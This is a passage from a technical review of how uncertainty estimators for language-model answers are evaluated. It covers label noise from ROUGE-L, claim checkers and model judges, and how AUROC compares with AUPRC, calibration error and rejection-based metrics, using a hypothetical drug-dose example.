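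This share favours short answers. F1@K, a score from HalluLens that Agnimo and colleagues use, offsets this by combining precision with recall, measured against a target of $K$ supported claims. If $S$ of an answer's $n$ claims are supported, precision is $S/n$ and recall is $S/K$, capped at 1. When $S \le K$, the combined score is $2S/(n+K)$. Agnimo and colleagues set $K$ to 32 and count an answer as an error if it scores below 0.5. An answer with eight claims, all true, scores 0.40 and counts as an error, while one with 64 claims, 40 of them false, scores exactly 0.50 and passes. That may be reasonable for encyclopaedia articles, where a short reply omits a lot, but it means the label depends on coverage as well as truth.

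Experts can consider how serious an error is, but checking by hand is expensive. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) reports a cost of about $7.50 per claim, with three annotators who had to find evidence for each one. At that price, checking 400 answers with 25 claims each would cost $75,000. Two new annotators relabelled 50 of the claims, and both agreed with the original label on 94% of them, although they worked from passages that the original annotators had already found.

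Other tests need no judgement, because software can compute or check the right output. Such outputs include program code, the option letters in multiple-choice clinical tests, and the long computed answers in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026). Software can't compute or check the answer to a patient's question about a drug in this way.

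The table applies seven labelling rules to three replies about dorvexatine. The first four rules compare each reply with "4 mg once a day", and the last three check its claims against a complete and accurate drug leaflet.

| An answer is correct if | Four sentences, 40 mg | Four sentences, 4 mg | "40 mg once a day" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1 is at least 0.3 | Wrong (0.19) | Wrong (0.24) | Correct (0.80) |
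| ROUGE-L F1 is at least 0.1 | Correct (0.19) | Correct (0.24) | Correct (0.80) |
| ROUGE-L recall is 1 | Wrong (0.80) | Correct (1.00) | Wrong (0.80) |
| The reference supports every claim | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| At least half its claims are true | Correct (0.88) | Correct (1.00) | Correct (0.50) |
| F1@32 is at least 0.5 | Wrong (0.35) | Wrong (0.40) | Wrong (0.06) |
| It contains no false claim | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |

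Only two of the rules accept the right dose and reject the wrong one in every reply. ROUGE-L recall does so partly by luck. It counts only the reference words, so an answer with the right dose and a dangerously wrong statement about pregnancy would pass.

Several of these rules turn a graded score into a yes or no, because AUROC needs two classes. The label can then depend on the choice of threshold. If the score is the share of true claims, the 40 mg answer would count as correct at a threshold of 0.8 and incorrect at 0.9. Published studies often use 0.3 or 0.5 for ROUGE-L. On their own data, Valjakka and colleagues found that thresholds between 0.03 and 0.07 agreed best with human labels, and even then the agreement was mediocre.

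### When label errors are random

Wrong labels do not always spoil a comparison between estimators. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes label errors that are independent of the uncertainty score from those that are related to it.

Take the independent case. Let $A$ be the true AUROC, $P$ the share of "correct" labels that are right, and $N$ the share of "incorrect" labels that are right. The measured AUROC compares a random item labelled incorrect with a random item labelled correct, and any such pair falls into one of four cases:

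| Labels in the pair | Chance of this case | Chance that the item labelled incorrect scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Both are right | $PN$ | $A$ |
| Both are wrong | $(1-P)(1-N)$ | $1-A$ |
| Only the "correct" label is right | $P(1-N)$ | 0.5 |
| Only the "incorrect" label is right | $(1-P)N$ | 0.5 |

In the last two cases both items are truly correct or both are truly wrong, so either is equally likely to score higher. Multiplying along each row, adding the results and simplifying gives:

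$$A_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (P + N - 1)(A - 0.5)$$

With $P = N = 0.9$, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74 and a true 0.70 as 0.66. Every estimator's AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so their expected ranking stays the same, but the smaller gaps make it easier for chance to change the ranking in a small test. The expected ranking reverses only if $P + N$ is below 1, which would require very bad labels.

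The Vicuna results fit this formula. Claim-conditioned probability dropped from 0.78 to 0.66, which implies that $P + N - 1$ is about 0.57. The same factor would lower sequence probability from 0.67 to 0.60, the value Fadeeva and colleagues measured with the automatic labels. The close match may be partly luck, because only 100 claims were checked by hand.

*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula $A(1-2p) + p$ for labels flipped at random with probability $p$. This is the special case $P = N = 1 - p$, which holds when right and wrong items are equally common. In long answers, wrong claims are often much rarer than right ones, and the same rate of labelling errors then distorts the measured AUROC more. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are false and a checker mislabels 10% of each kind. It marks 90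 false claims and 90 true ones as false, so $N$ is only 0.5. $P$ is 0.99, and a useful estimator with a true AUROC of 0.80 looks poor, with a measured AUROC of 0.65.

### When labels and scores share a bias

If something affects both the labels and the uncertainty score, the order of the estimators can change too. Length is the obvious candidate. Suppose half of all answers are long, and half are right regardless of length. A labelling rule marks the short answers perfectly but marks every long answer wrong. Now compare two scores:

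- The first is simply the length of the answer. It carries no information about correctness, so its true AUROC is 0.5. Under these labels it is measured as 0.83, because every long answer counts as an error.
- The second is a good estimator that is unrelated to length, with a true AUROC of 0.80. A third of the "incorrect" labels are false, so it is measured as 0.70.

The useless score wins by a wide margin. A larger test set would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

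Santilli and colleagues prove that a score's AUROC is too high if the labelling rule tends to wrongly accept answers that the score rates as certain, and too low if it tends to wrongly accept answers that the score rates as uncertain. Factors other than length can distort AUROC in this way. For example, an answer with unusual words may have low token probabilities and also share few words with the reference.

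To see whether this happens in practice, they compared eight estimators on four question sets (TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and SimpleQA) with four models of about 7 billion parameters. They kept the answers and uncertainty scores fixed and changed only the labels. The seven labelling functions were ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L, SQuAD's word-overlap score, BERTScore, SentenceBERT, AlignScore and Qwen2.5 72B prompted to act as a judge. AlignScore is a smaller model trained to estimate whether one text agrees with another.

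The ranking of the estimators depended on which correctness labels were used. Sequence probability, perplexity and classifiers trained on hidden states changed rank the most. As a control, the researchers used the number of tokens or characters in an answer as an uncertainty score. These length baselines were competitive when the labels came from word overlap or embeddings, but ranked last when they came from AlignScore or the prompted judge.

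Four people then marked each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5 7B. AlignScore and the prompted judge agreed most closely with their marks, followed by ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1. Most of the other overlap and embedding labels agreed poorly, and some thresholds gave nearly every answer the same label. ROUGE-L F1 strongly favoured short answers, while AlignScore separated right from wrong answers at any length.

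This is good evidence against word-overlap labels, even though the models are old. It is weaker evidence about long answers, because the models were told to answer in a single brief sentence. The annotators also had to ignore their own knowledge and judge only whether the answer meant the same as the reference, accepting additional details unless these introduced a contradiction. In a four-sentence answer about a drug, annotators following that instruction would accept any false claim that the reference did not address.

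### What happened when researchers re-labelled old tests

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025) repeats a standard comparison with two sets of labels, one from ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 and the other from GPT-4o mini as a judge. The table gives the AUROCs for Mistral 7B on NQ-Open. Eigenscore and effective rank are scores computed from the model's hidden states.

| Score | ROUGE-L labels | Judge labels |
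|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |

Semantic entropy moved from fourth place to first, and perplexity from third to last. Random label errors could have reordered the scores like this only by chance. The change was much smaller for Llama 3.1 8B, where perplexity averaged 0.715 under ROUGE-L and 0.725 under the judge. Most of the gaps narrowed when the prompt included five example answers, which made the format more uniform.

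ROUGE-L's treatment of length explains much of the difference. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the threshold, whether or not they were right. Janiak and colleagues also repeated sentences within the model's answers, which added words but no information. On NQ-Open, four repetitions raised the AUROC under ROUGE-L labels from 0.852 to 0.964.

The comparison with human labels used 200 answers, chosen to include many on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed. Agreement with the human labels was 0.72 for the judge and 0.14 for ROUGE-L. A random sample would have contained more easy cases, so this comparison makes ROUGE-L look worse than it would on ordinary answers.

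Length remained a strong signal after the re-labelling, which seems to contradict Santilli and colleagues. With example answers in the prompt and the judge's labels, the average length of several samples had a mean AUROC of 0.71 for Mistral and 0.72 for Llama, compared with 0.73 and 0.77 for semantic entropy. This may be because the models in this study often ignored the instruction to be brief, so length varied more.

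A link between length and error may also be real. Agnimo and colleagues used RAGTruth, a collection in which people marked every passage that the supplied documents did not support. For Llama 2 13B, the share of answers with at least one unsupported passage rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of answers to 85% in the longest. The number of tokens had an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any of the 46 uncertainty estimators. Among answers of similar length, its AUROC fell to between 0.54 and 0.57.

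Longer answers are more likely to be wrong partly because they have more chances to contain at least one error. An uncertainty score that rises with length therefore helps predict errors, but no more than a word count would. Researchers can check whether a score does more than track length by reporting length as a baseline and comparing answers of similar length, as Agnimo and colleagues did.

Researchers can improve an estimator's ranking by choosing a labelling function that favours it. Ielanskyi and colleagues looked for the labelling function that improved each estimator's ranking most. Perplexity was among the top three estimators in 12.5% of tests with labels averaged over several judges, and in 44.4% with the most favourable labels. The share rose from 12.5% to 33.3% for semantic entropy, and from 31.2% to 56.2% for answer length.

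Using a single model judge introduces noise. Across different judges and prompts, the standard deviation of an estimator's AUROC reached 0.04, about as large as many published differences between methods. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend computing the AUROC separately with each judge and averaging the results, which reduces this noise but cannot remove an error that all the judges make. Averaging over four judges roughly halves the standard deviation, and using more than ten adds little.

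### The wording of the judge's instructions

A capable judge can still produce bad labels if its instructions are vague. Valjakka and colleagues collected 900 answers from three small models to questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA. Human annotators marked the answers for factual correctness and could look up details missing from the reference. The researchers gave seven model judges a prompt based on either faithfulness to the reference or factual correctness.

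Two human annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Answers from | Faithfulness prompt | Factual correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Llama 3 8B | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.4 | Gemma 2 9B | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mistral 7B | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Llama 3 8B | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemma 2 9B | 0.74 | 0.76 |
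| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 0.71 |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 accepted only three of Mistral's 300 answers, although the annotators had accepted 147. The references were short and the answers added details, so a literal reading of the prompt led it to reject nearly all of them. The factual prompt helped by telling the judge that a detail missing from the reference is not necessarily false. Longer, more elaborate versions of that prompt did not help further. Claude Opus 4.7 gave similar labels with either prompt.

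The error counts for Llama's answers give $P = 0.92$ and $N = 0.86$ for the factual prompt, so a true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as 0.73 if the errors were random. For the faithfulness prompt, $P = 0.98$ and $N = 0.55$, and the measured AUROC would be 0.66. But the errors are unlikely to be random. Longer answers contain more additions for a strict judge to reject, so the judge can reproduce the length bias of ROUGE-L. When Valjakka and colleagues removed the additions from a set of answers, the share of correct answers that the judge wrongly rejected fell from 53% to 23%.

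Checking claims separately avoids some of this, but the checker still has to be right about each claim. Min and colleagues reported in *FActScore* that their automatic checker came within 2 percentage points of the human result for the overall share of a model's claims that are supported. Mistaken approvals and mistaken rejections cancel out in that share. Labelling ChatGPT's claims by coin flip would have come within 8.3 points, since 58.3% of them were supported, but an AUROC computed from those labels would be 0.5. The 2-point figure is therefore not evidence that the checker's labels are accurate enough to test an estimator.

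The errors also tend to make answers look more accurate than they are. When ChatGPT did the checking, most of its mistakes involved approving unsupported claims. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) found that a related automatic score was up to 8 points higher than the human score, although it ranked the models in the same order. The splitting step can also hide errors. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that a language model may alter a claim while extracting it, such as by replacing a false date of birth with the true one. If an answer gave a dose of "40 mg" and the splitter changed it to the correct "4 mg", the checker would approve the claim even though the patient had read the wrong dose.

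### Judges that make the same mistakes

Santilli and colleagues prefer model judges to the alternatives, but warn that if the same model both judges the answers and helps compute the uncertainty score, its errors will probably affect both. Suppose a model has learned that the dose of dorvexatine is 40 mg, which is ten times the correct dose, and repeats this in every sample, so that semantic entropy is low. If it then judges the answer from memory, it marks 40 mg as correct, and the test records a success even though the estimator has missed the error. A different judge model that had learned the same wrong dose would have the same effect.

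They reply that good judges make few errors, which limits the distortion. A reference answer or a retrieved document also helps, because the judge no longer has to rely on its memory for the dose. Agnimo and colleagues tested a different judge, replacing Llama 3.1 70B with a Qwen model. Qwen found fewer errors in long answers, but the comparison between estimators did not change, because both judges ranked the answers in much the same order of quality. This suggests that differences in strictness between judges have little effect on the comparison, but it cannot rule out mistakes that Llama and Qwen share.

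### Agreement with medical experts

In specialised fields, a general model may also lack the knowledge to mark the answers. The evidence from medicine is mixed, and results seem to depend largely on how precisely the task is defined.

Automated judges agree closely with human graders when they have a detailed list of points to check. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), an automated grader's 1,296 judgements on single criteria agreed with the majority of three physicians with a kappa of 0.86. Individual physicians reached 0.81 against a reference based on their colleagues' marks. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 mini agreed with trained annotators on 95.4% of 3,864 such judgements, all on one model's answers. In both studies, the criteria contained much of the medical knowledge needed for grading.

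Broader scoring is harder. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) assembled 9,217 physician scores for open-ended answers about diagnosis and treatment. They gave the physicians' scoring guides to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and five open models. On three of five tasks, the best model agreed with physicians at least as often as physicians agreed with one another. On the other two, it fell short by 5 and 11 percentage points.

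No single judge reached the physicians' level on all five tasks, and a developer could not easily have guessed which to use. On diagnostic cases scored on a 19-point scale, Gemini matched the physicians' scores 68% of the time, while Claude and GPT-5 matched them 28% to 30% of the time. Claude was the harshest of the three on one task and the most lenient on another. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a comparison in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and recommends testing a judge separately on each criterion.

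Buckley and colleagues also found two encouraging results. First, the three commercial judges did not systematically favour their own answers, although a judge could still share a false belief with the model that wrote the answer. Second, training a 32-billion-parameter model on 2 to 46 physician-scored cases per task improved it by 4 to 15 points and brought it to the physicians' level on three of the five tasks. Putting scored examples in the prompt instead gave inconsistent results.

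Physicians are an imperfect standard. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians marked models' answers as correct or not. Pairs of physicians agreed on 84% of answers on average (kappa 0.61). If they made independent mistakes at the same rate, each would be right about 91% of the time. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, an estimator with a true AUROC of 0.80 would then score 0.75 against one physician's labels and 0.79 against the majority vote of three. Voting helps less if the physicians disagree because the question is ambiguous.

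When a judge is used to compare estimators, whether its mistakes are related to the uncertainty scores matters more than its overall agreement with physicians. A judge that agrees with physicians on 95% of answers could still distort the ranking of estimators if most of its mistakes were on long answers, while a less accurate judge whose mistakes were random would leave the ranking intact. None of these medical studies compared the judges' mistakes with uncertainty scores. A hospital testing an estimator could make this comparison on a small scale by having physicians mark a few hundred answers of varied length and checking whether the judge's error rate changes with the estimator's score.

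## What AUROC measures and what it leaves out

Even when every label is right, AUROC measures only how well a score ranks wrong items above correct ones. A patient reading about dorvexatine cannot learn from it how likely the stated dose is to be wrong.

### Counting pairs

Suppose a pharmacist has checked eight claims about drugs, and an estimator has given each one an uncertainty score:

| Claim | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
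|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Label | wrong | correct | wrong | wrong | correct | correct | correct | correct |

Three claims are wrong and five are correct, so there are 15 ways to pair a wrong claim with a correct one. A scores higher than all five correct claims, C higher than four of them, and D higher than three. D also ties with E, which counts as half. The total is 12.5 out of 15, so the AUROC is 0.83. In general, with $n_w$ wrong claims, $n_c$ correct claims and uncertainty scores $u$:

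$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_w n_c}\sum_{i\ \text{wrong}}\ \sum_{j\ \text{correct}}\left(\mathbb{1}[u_i > u_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[u_i = u_j]\right)$$

The formula in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) omits the half credit for ties and would give 0.80 here. The difference is larger for coarse scores such as discrete semantic entropy, which is exactly zero whenever all the samples agree and so produces many ties. Without the half credit, an estimator that gave every claim the same score would get 0, the same as a perfectly reversed ranking, instead of 0.5.

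AUROC is also an area. The letters ROC stand for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from radar research. To draw the ROC curve, researchers lower the threshold for flagging a claim step by step, and plot the share of wrong claims they catch against the share of correct claims they flag by mistake:

| Flag claims that score at least | Wrong claims flagged | Correct claims flagged |
|---|---|---|
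| 0.9 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.7 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.6 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.4 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| 0.1 | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 |

The area under the line through these points is again 0.83. The line slopes between the thresholds of 0.6 and 0.4 because D and E cross the threshold together, and this slope accounts for the half point.

### What a value of 0.7 means

An AUROC of 0.7 means that the wrong claim has the higher score in 70% of pairs of one wrong and one correct claim, with ties counted as half. It doesn't mean that the score classifies 70% of claims correctly, or that a flagged claim has a 70% chance of being wrong. If the scores of wrong and correct claims follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 20% of the correct claims catches about 46% of the wrong ones. At an AUROC of 0.83, a threshold that flags the same share of correct claims catches about 70% of the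 wrong ones.

A value below 0.5 means correct items tend to have the higher scores. Reversing the sign of the score turns 0.3 into 0.7, but a developer has to know beforehand that the score needs reversing. Agnimo and colleagues tested Mahalanobis distance, a score that measures how unusual an answer's hidden states are. On questions about things that don't exist, its AUROC was 0.18 with Llama 2 7B and 0.60 with Llama 2 13B. If reversed, it would have been the best score for the smaller model but worse than chance for the larger one.

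Two scores with the same AUROC can also suit different jobs. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are wrong. An "alarm" score puts 50 of the wrong claims at the top of the list, and an "all-clear" score puts 450 of the correct claims at the bottom. If each orders the remaining claims at random, both have an AUROC of 0.75. A reviewer with time to check 50 claims would find 50 errors using the alarm score and about nine using the all-clear score. A patient who wants to know which claims are safe to act on would prefer the all-clear score, which identifies 450 with no errors among them. With the alarm score, the 950 claims below the top 50 still include 50 errors in random positions.

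### When errors are rare

AUROC doesn't change with the share of errors, because each comparison is between one wrong claim and one correct claim. But a user sees all the flagged claims together. The table shows two sets of 1,000 claims, with a threshold that flags 70% of the wrong claims and 20% of the correct ones in each.

| | A tenth of claims wrong | Half of claims wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims flagged | 70 of 100 | 350 of 500 |
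| Correct claims flagged | 180 of 900 | 100 of 500 |
| Share of flagged claims that are wrong | 28% | 78% |
| Share of unflagged claims that are wrong | 4% | 27% |

Both sets have the same ROC curve, but most flags are false alarms in one and correct in the other. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to testing image-analysis software, gives an example with an AUROC of 0.95 but an average precision of only 0.32.

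Average precision summarises the precision-recall curve, which plots the share of flagged claims that are wrong (precision) against the share of wrong claims that are flagged (recall). It is the usual way to calculate the area under that curve, or AUPRC. If $P_k$ and $R_k$ are the precision and recall at the $k$-th threshold:

$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_k (R_k - R_{k-1})\,P_k$$

For the eight claims above, recall rises by a third at each of the thresholds 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, where precision is 1, 2/3 and 3/5, so the average precision is 0.76. If there were ten copies of each correct claim, the AUROC would still be 0.83, but precision at 0.6 and 0.4 would drop to 2/12 and 3/23, and the average precision to 0.43.

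An uninformative score gets an AUPRC equal to the error rate, so the baseline for AUPRC varies between sets of claims. Agnimo and colleagues labelled the same answers from Mistral 7B in two ways. When any unsupported passage counted as an error, 67% of answers were errors, and the best AUPRC among 45 estimators was 0.84. When only answers with both a contradiction and invented information counted as errors, the error rate was 16% and the best AUPRC was 0.34. The best AUROC hardly changed, from 0.76 to 0.77. The lower AUPRC is the better result relative to its baseline, at about twice the error rate, compared with 1.3 times for the higher one.

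Joining the points of a precision-recall curve with straight lines can also overstate the area under it. According to Agnimo and colleagues, when every answer gets the same score, this method gives an area of (1 + error rate) / 2. If a tenth of the answers were wrong, that would be 0.55 instead of 0.10.

### The case for keeping AUROC

Many researchers believe that AUPRC is better than AUROC when errors are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, searched more than 1.5 million papers for the origin of this belief. They found that writers often cited no source for it, or cited papers that do not argue it.

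In their own analysis, the difference comes from which ranking mistakes count most. When a correct claim scores just above a wrong one, like B and C in the earlier table, swapping the two raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the list, here by 1/15. The swap raises AUPRC by more if the two claims are near the top. AUPRC therefore suits a reviewer who can check only the most suspicious claims. The alarm score would have an AUPRC of 0.60 and the all-clear score 0.18. But if a missed error does far more harm than a needless check, as with drug doses, the worst mistakes are wrong claims that look certain, and these are near the bottom of the list, where AUPRC gives mistakes the least weight.

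AUPRC can also favour groups with more errors. McDermott and colleagues simulated a population with two groups, in which 5% and 1% of cases were positive. At each step, they made the small change to the ranking that most improved either AUROC or AUPRC. Choosing changes by AUROC improved the ranking in both groups, while choosing by AUPRC improved it mainly in the 5% group and, in the more realistic version of the simulation, made it worse in the 1% group. On real datasets, the same pattern appeared where the groups' rates of positive cases differed widely, but results were mixed elsewhere. A hospital that chose an estimator by AUPRC could end up with one that works on obscure drugs, where the model makes many errors, but not on common ones.

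McDermott and colleagues see no reason to value one ranking correction above another when comparing estimators with no particular use in mind, which favours AUROC. AUROC also needs no threshold, and it can compare estimators on different scales, such as an entropy in nats and a probability between 0 and 1. *Resolving power* (2023) points out that the precision-recall curve is an imprecise estimate in small samples with few errors.

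The choice between AUROC and AUPRC often matters little for ranking estimators. The two measures can disagree about which of two estimators is better only if the estimators' ROC curves cross. In Agnimo and colleagues' 12 combinations of task and model, the rankings by the two measures had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99. But even an estimator that ranks first on both measures may not be good enough to use.

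### One answer or many

A patient reading a single answer wants to know which of its sentences to doubt. Evaluations usually compute AUROC over claims pooled from all the answers in a test, and this pooled AUROC can be high even if the uncertainty score doesn't separate correct claims from incorrect ones within any single answer.

Suppose an easy question gets an answer with nine true claims and one false one, and the estimator gives all ten a confidence of 0.9. A hard question gets an answer with one true claim and nine false ones, all with a confidence of 0.3. Pooling the claims gives ten true and ten false ones, and so 100 pairs:

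| True claim from | False claim from | Pairs | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy answer | Hard answer | 81 | 81 |
| Easy answer | Easy answer | 9 (ties) | 4.5 |
| Hard answer | Hard answer | 9 (ties) | 4.5 |
| Hard answer | Easy answer | 1 | 0 |

The pooled AUROC is 0.90, but the AUROC within each answer is 0.5 because all the claims in an answer have the same score. The estimator distinguishes the hard question from the easy one, but it cannot identify the one false claim in the answer to the easy question. Amit and colleagues, who give the same warning, call the pooled version macro-AUROC and the within-answer version micro-AUROC.

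Even in a large test, pooled AUROC mostly compares claims about different subjects. If a test has 500 answers, each with the same number of true claims and the same number of false claims, only one in 500 pairs of a true and a false claim comes from a single answer. An estimator that can find the wrong claim within an answer will usually do well on the other pairs too, but so will one that only detects obscure subjects.

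Conversely, pooled AUROC can understate how well an estimator ranks claims within each answer. Suppose one answer has a true claim with a confidence of 0.9 and a false one with 0.8, while another has a true claim with 0.5 and a false one with 0.4. The ranking is perfect within each answer, but the pooled AUROC is 0.75 because the true claim at 0.5 ranks below the false claim at 0.8. This would not affect a patient reading only one of the answers, but the pooled figure would be the relevant one for a hospital that sends the most doubtful claims from all its answers to one pharmacist.

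Within-answer AUROC cannot be computed for an answer whose claims are all true, because it has no pairs of true and false claims to compare. Such answers drop out of the average, although a good model will produce many of them. The score is also coarse for an answer with few errors. If the wrong dose is the second most doubtful of the eight claims about dorvexatine, the AUROC for that answer is 6/7, or 0.86, and it falls to 5/7, or 0.71, if the dose is third. Researchers also have to decide whether to weight every answer or every pair equally when averaging.

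### Comparing two models

An estimator's AUROC can fall when a model improves. Suppose a small model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Of its 40 errors, 20 are guesses that change from sample to sample, and the estimator gives these an uncertainty of 1. The other 20 are misconceptions that the model repeats every time, and the estimator gives these 0, the same as the correct answers. Half of the errors score above every correct answer and half tie with them, so the AUROC is 0.75.

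A larger model answers the 20 guessed questions correctly but keeps the 20 misconceptions. Every answer has an uncertainty of 0, so the AUROC is 0.5. Someone who trusts only unflagged answers is still better off with the large model, where 20 of 100 unflagged answers are wrong, than with the small one, where 20 of 80 are. A reader who compared only the AUROCs could conclude that uncertainty scores work on the small model and fail on the large one. The case is artificial, but Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer varying errors and about as many self-consistent ones.

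AUROC is hard to compare across models because each model makes different errors, and AUROC depends on how hard those errors are to detect. Comparing several estimators on one model's answers avoids this problem because the errors stay the same.

Excluding refusals can also change which answers are scored. On one set of short questions, Agnimo and colleagues left out replies if the model declined to answer or the judge could not verify them. This removed 233 of 2,000 replies for Llama 2 7B and 45 for Mistral 7B. With a different judge, it removed 511 for Llama 2 7B. If a model tends to decline when it is most uncertain, these exclusions remove some of the cases where an uncertainty score should be most useful.

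### Turning a graded answer into right or wrong

AUROC requires each answer's quality to be reduced to right or wrong, which discards all differences within each class. If the threshold is 0.5, answers with a quality of 0.05 and 0.49 count as equally wrong, and AUROC never compares them. An answer with a quality of 0.51 counts as right, even though it is barely better than the one at 0.49.

Agnimo and colleagues scored long encyclopaedia-style answers with F1@32, which combines the share of supported claims with a target of 32 supported claims, and then varied the threshold. The table gives their results for Llama 2 13B.

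| An answer is an error if F1@32 is below | Errors | Other answers | AUROC of sequence probability | AUROC of semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 993 | 1,006 | 0.562 | 0.558 |
| 0.5 | 1,729 | 270 | 0.589 | 0.577 |
| 0.7 | 1,973 | 26 | 0.566 | 0.678 |
| 0.9 | 1,999 | 0 | undefined | undefined |

The two estimators are nearly equal at the lower thresholds, but semantic entropy leads clearly at 0.7. That lead depends on only 26 good answers, which give each AUROC a standard error of about 0.05, so it may be partly luck. It could also be real, if semantic entropy is better at identifying the best answers than at separating bad from mediocre ones. Reporting AUROC only at a threshold of 0.5 would reveal neither possibility.

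### Calibration

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match the share of claims that are true, so that 90% of the claims with a confidence of 0.9 are true. AUROC does not measure calibration. It depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged.

The expected calibration error averages the gap between the share of correct claims (acc) and the confidence (conf) over $m$ bands $B_j$ of the $N$ claims:

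$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{|B_j|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_j) - \mathrm{conf}(B_j)\bigr|$$

The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, needs no bands. If $c_i$ is the confidence in a claim and $z_i$ is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for a wrong one, it is the average squared difference:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - z_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. The table compares two estimators on 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrong, using ten bands.

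| Confidence | AUROC | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 for correct claims, 0.85 for wrong ones | 1.00 | 0.094 | 0.072 |
| 0.90 for every claim | 0.50 | 0 | 0.090 |

The estimator with an AUROC of 1 ranks perfectly but is badly calibrated. If it labelled the dose of 40 mg "85% confident", the patient would probably take the tablets, although every claim with that label is false. The constant estimator is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish between claims. The Brier score reflects both ranking and calibration, so perfect ranking improves it here only from 0.090 to 0.072. It also depends on the error rate. Using the share of correct claims as the confidence for every claim gives a score of 0.09 when a tenth are wrong and 0.25 when half are.

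Bad calibration is easier to repair than bad ranking. A developer who has marked answers can see that answers scored 0.85 are wrong and relabel that score. Relabelling can't help the constant estimator, because it gives right and wrong answers the same score.

Calibration matters most for choosing a threshold. Suppose a pharmacist's check costs $5 and an uncaught error costs $500 on average. A check is then worthwhile if the chance of error is above 1%. If the score is calibrated, the pharmacist should check every claim with a confidence below 0.99. Otherwise the right threshold may be different, and the pharmacist couldn't work it out from the AUROC, even if it were 0.95.

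Many uncertainty scores, such as entropies, do not range from 0 to 1, so researchers have to convert them before measuring calibration. The measured error then depends partly on the conversion. Amit and colleagues compared several conversions and got the lowest calibration error by dividing the scores into bands and replacing each score with the share of correct items in its band, measured on separate examples. But this lowered AUROC, partly because all the scores in a band become tied, so with five bands only five different values remain. A smooth conversion that preserved the order of the scores left AUROC unchanged but gave a higher calibration error.

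Changing the model can also improve calibration while making ranking worse. In the same study, reasoning models prompted to think step by step had the lowest calibration error of the set-ups compared, but the worst ranking. These models made fewer mistakes than ordinary ones, so their lower AUROC may partly reflect which errors remained.

### Dropping the most uncertain answers

A developer who plans to withhold doubtful answers can measure the benefit directly by dropping the most uncertain ones and calculating the accuracy of the rest. The table shows this accuracy for the eight claims from the start of the section, averaged over the tie between D and E.

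| Claims dropped | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct, using the score | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Share correct, with perfect ranking | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Share correct, dropping at random | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Accuracy after rejection depends on the model as well as the estimator, so it is a fairer way to compare whole systems. In the earlier example of two models, withholding 20 of 100 answers leaves the small model with 75% correct and the large model with 80%, although the large model's AUROC is only 0.5.

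The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) condenses such a table into one number. It compares the area under the score's curve with the areas for random dropping and for a perfect ranker:

$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{score}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{perfect}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

A PRR of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than dropping claims at random, and negative values are worse than random. The PRR for the eight claims is 0.77, with the average taken over dropping zero to seven of them.

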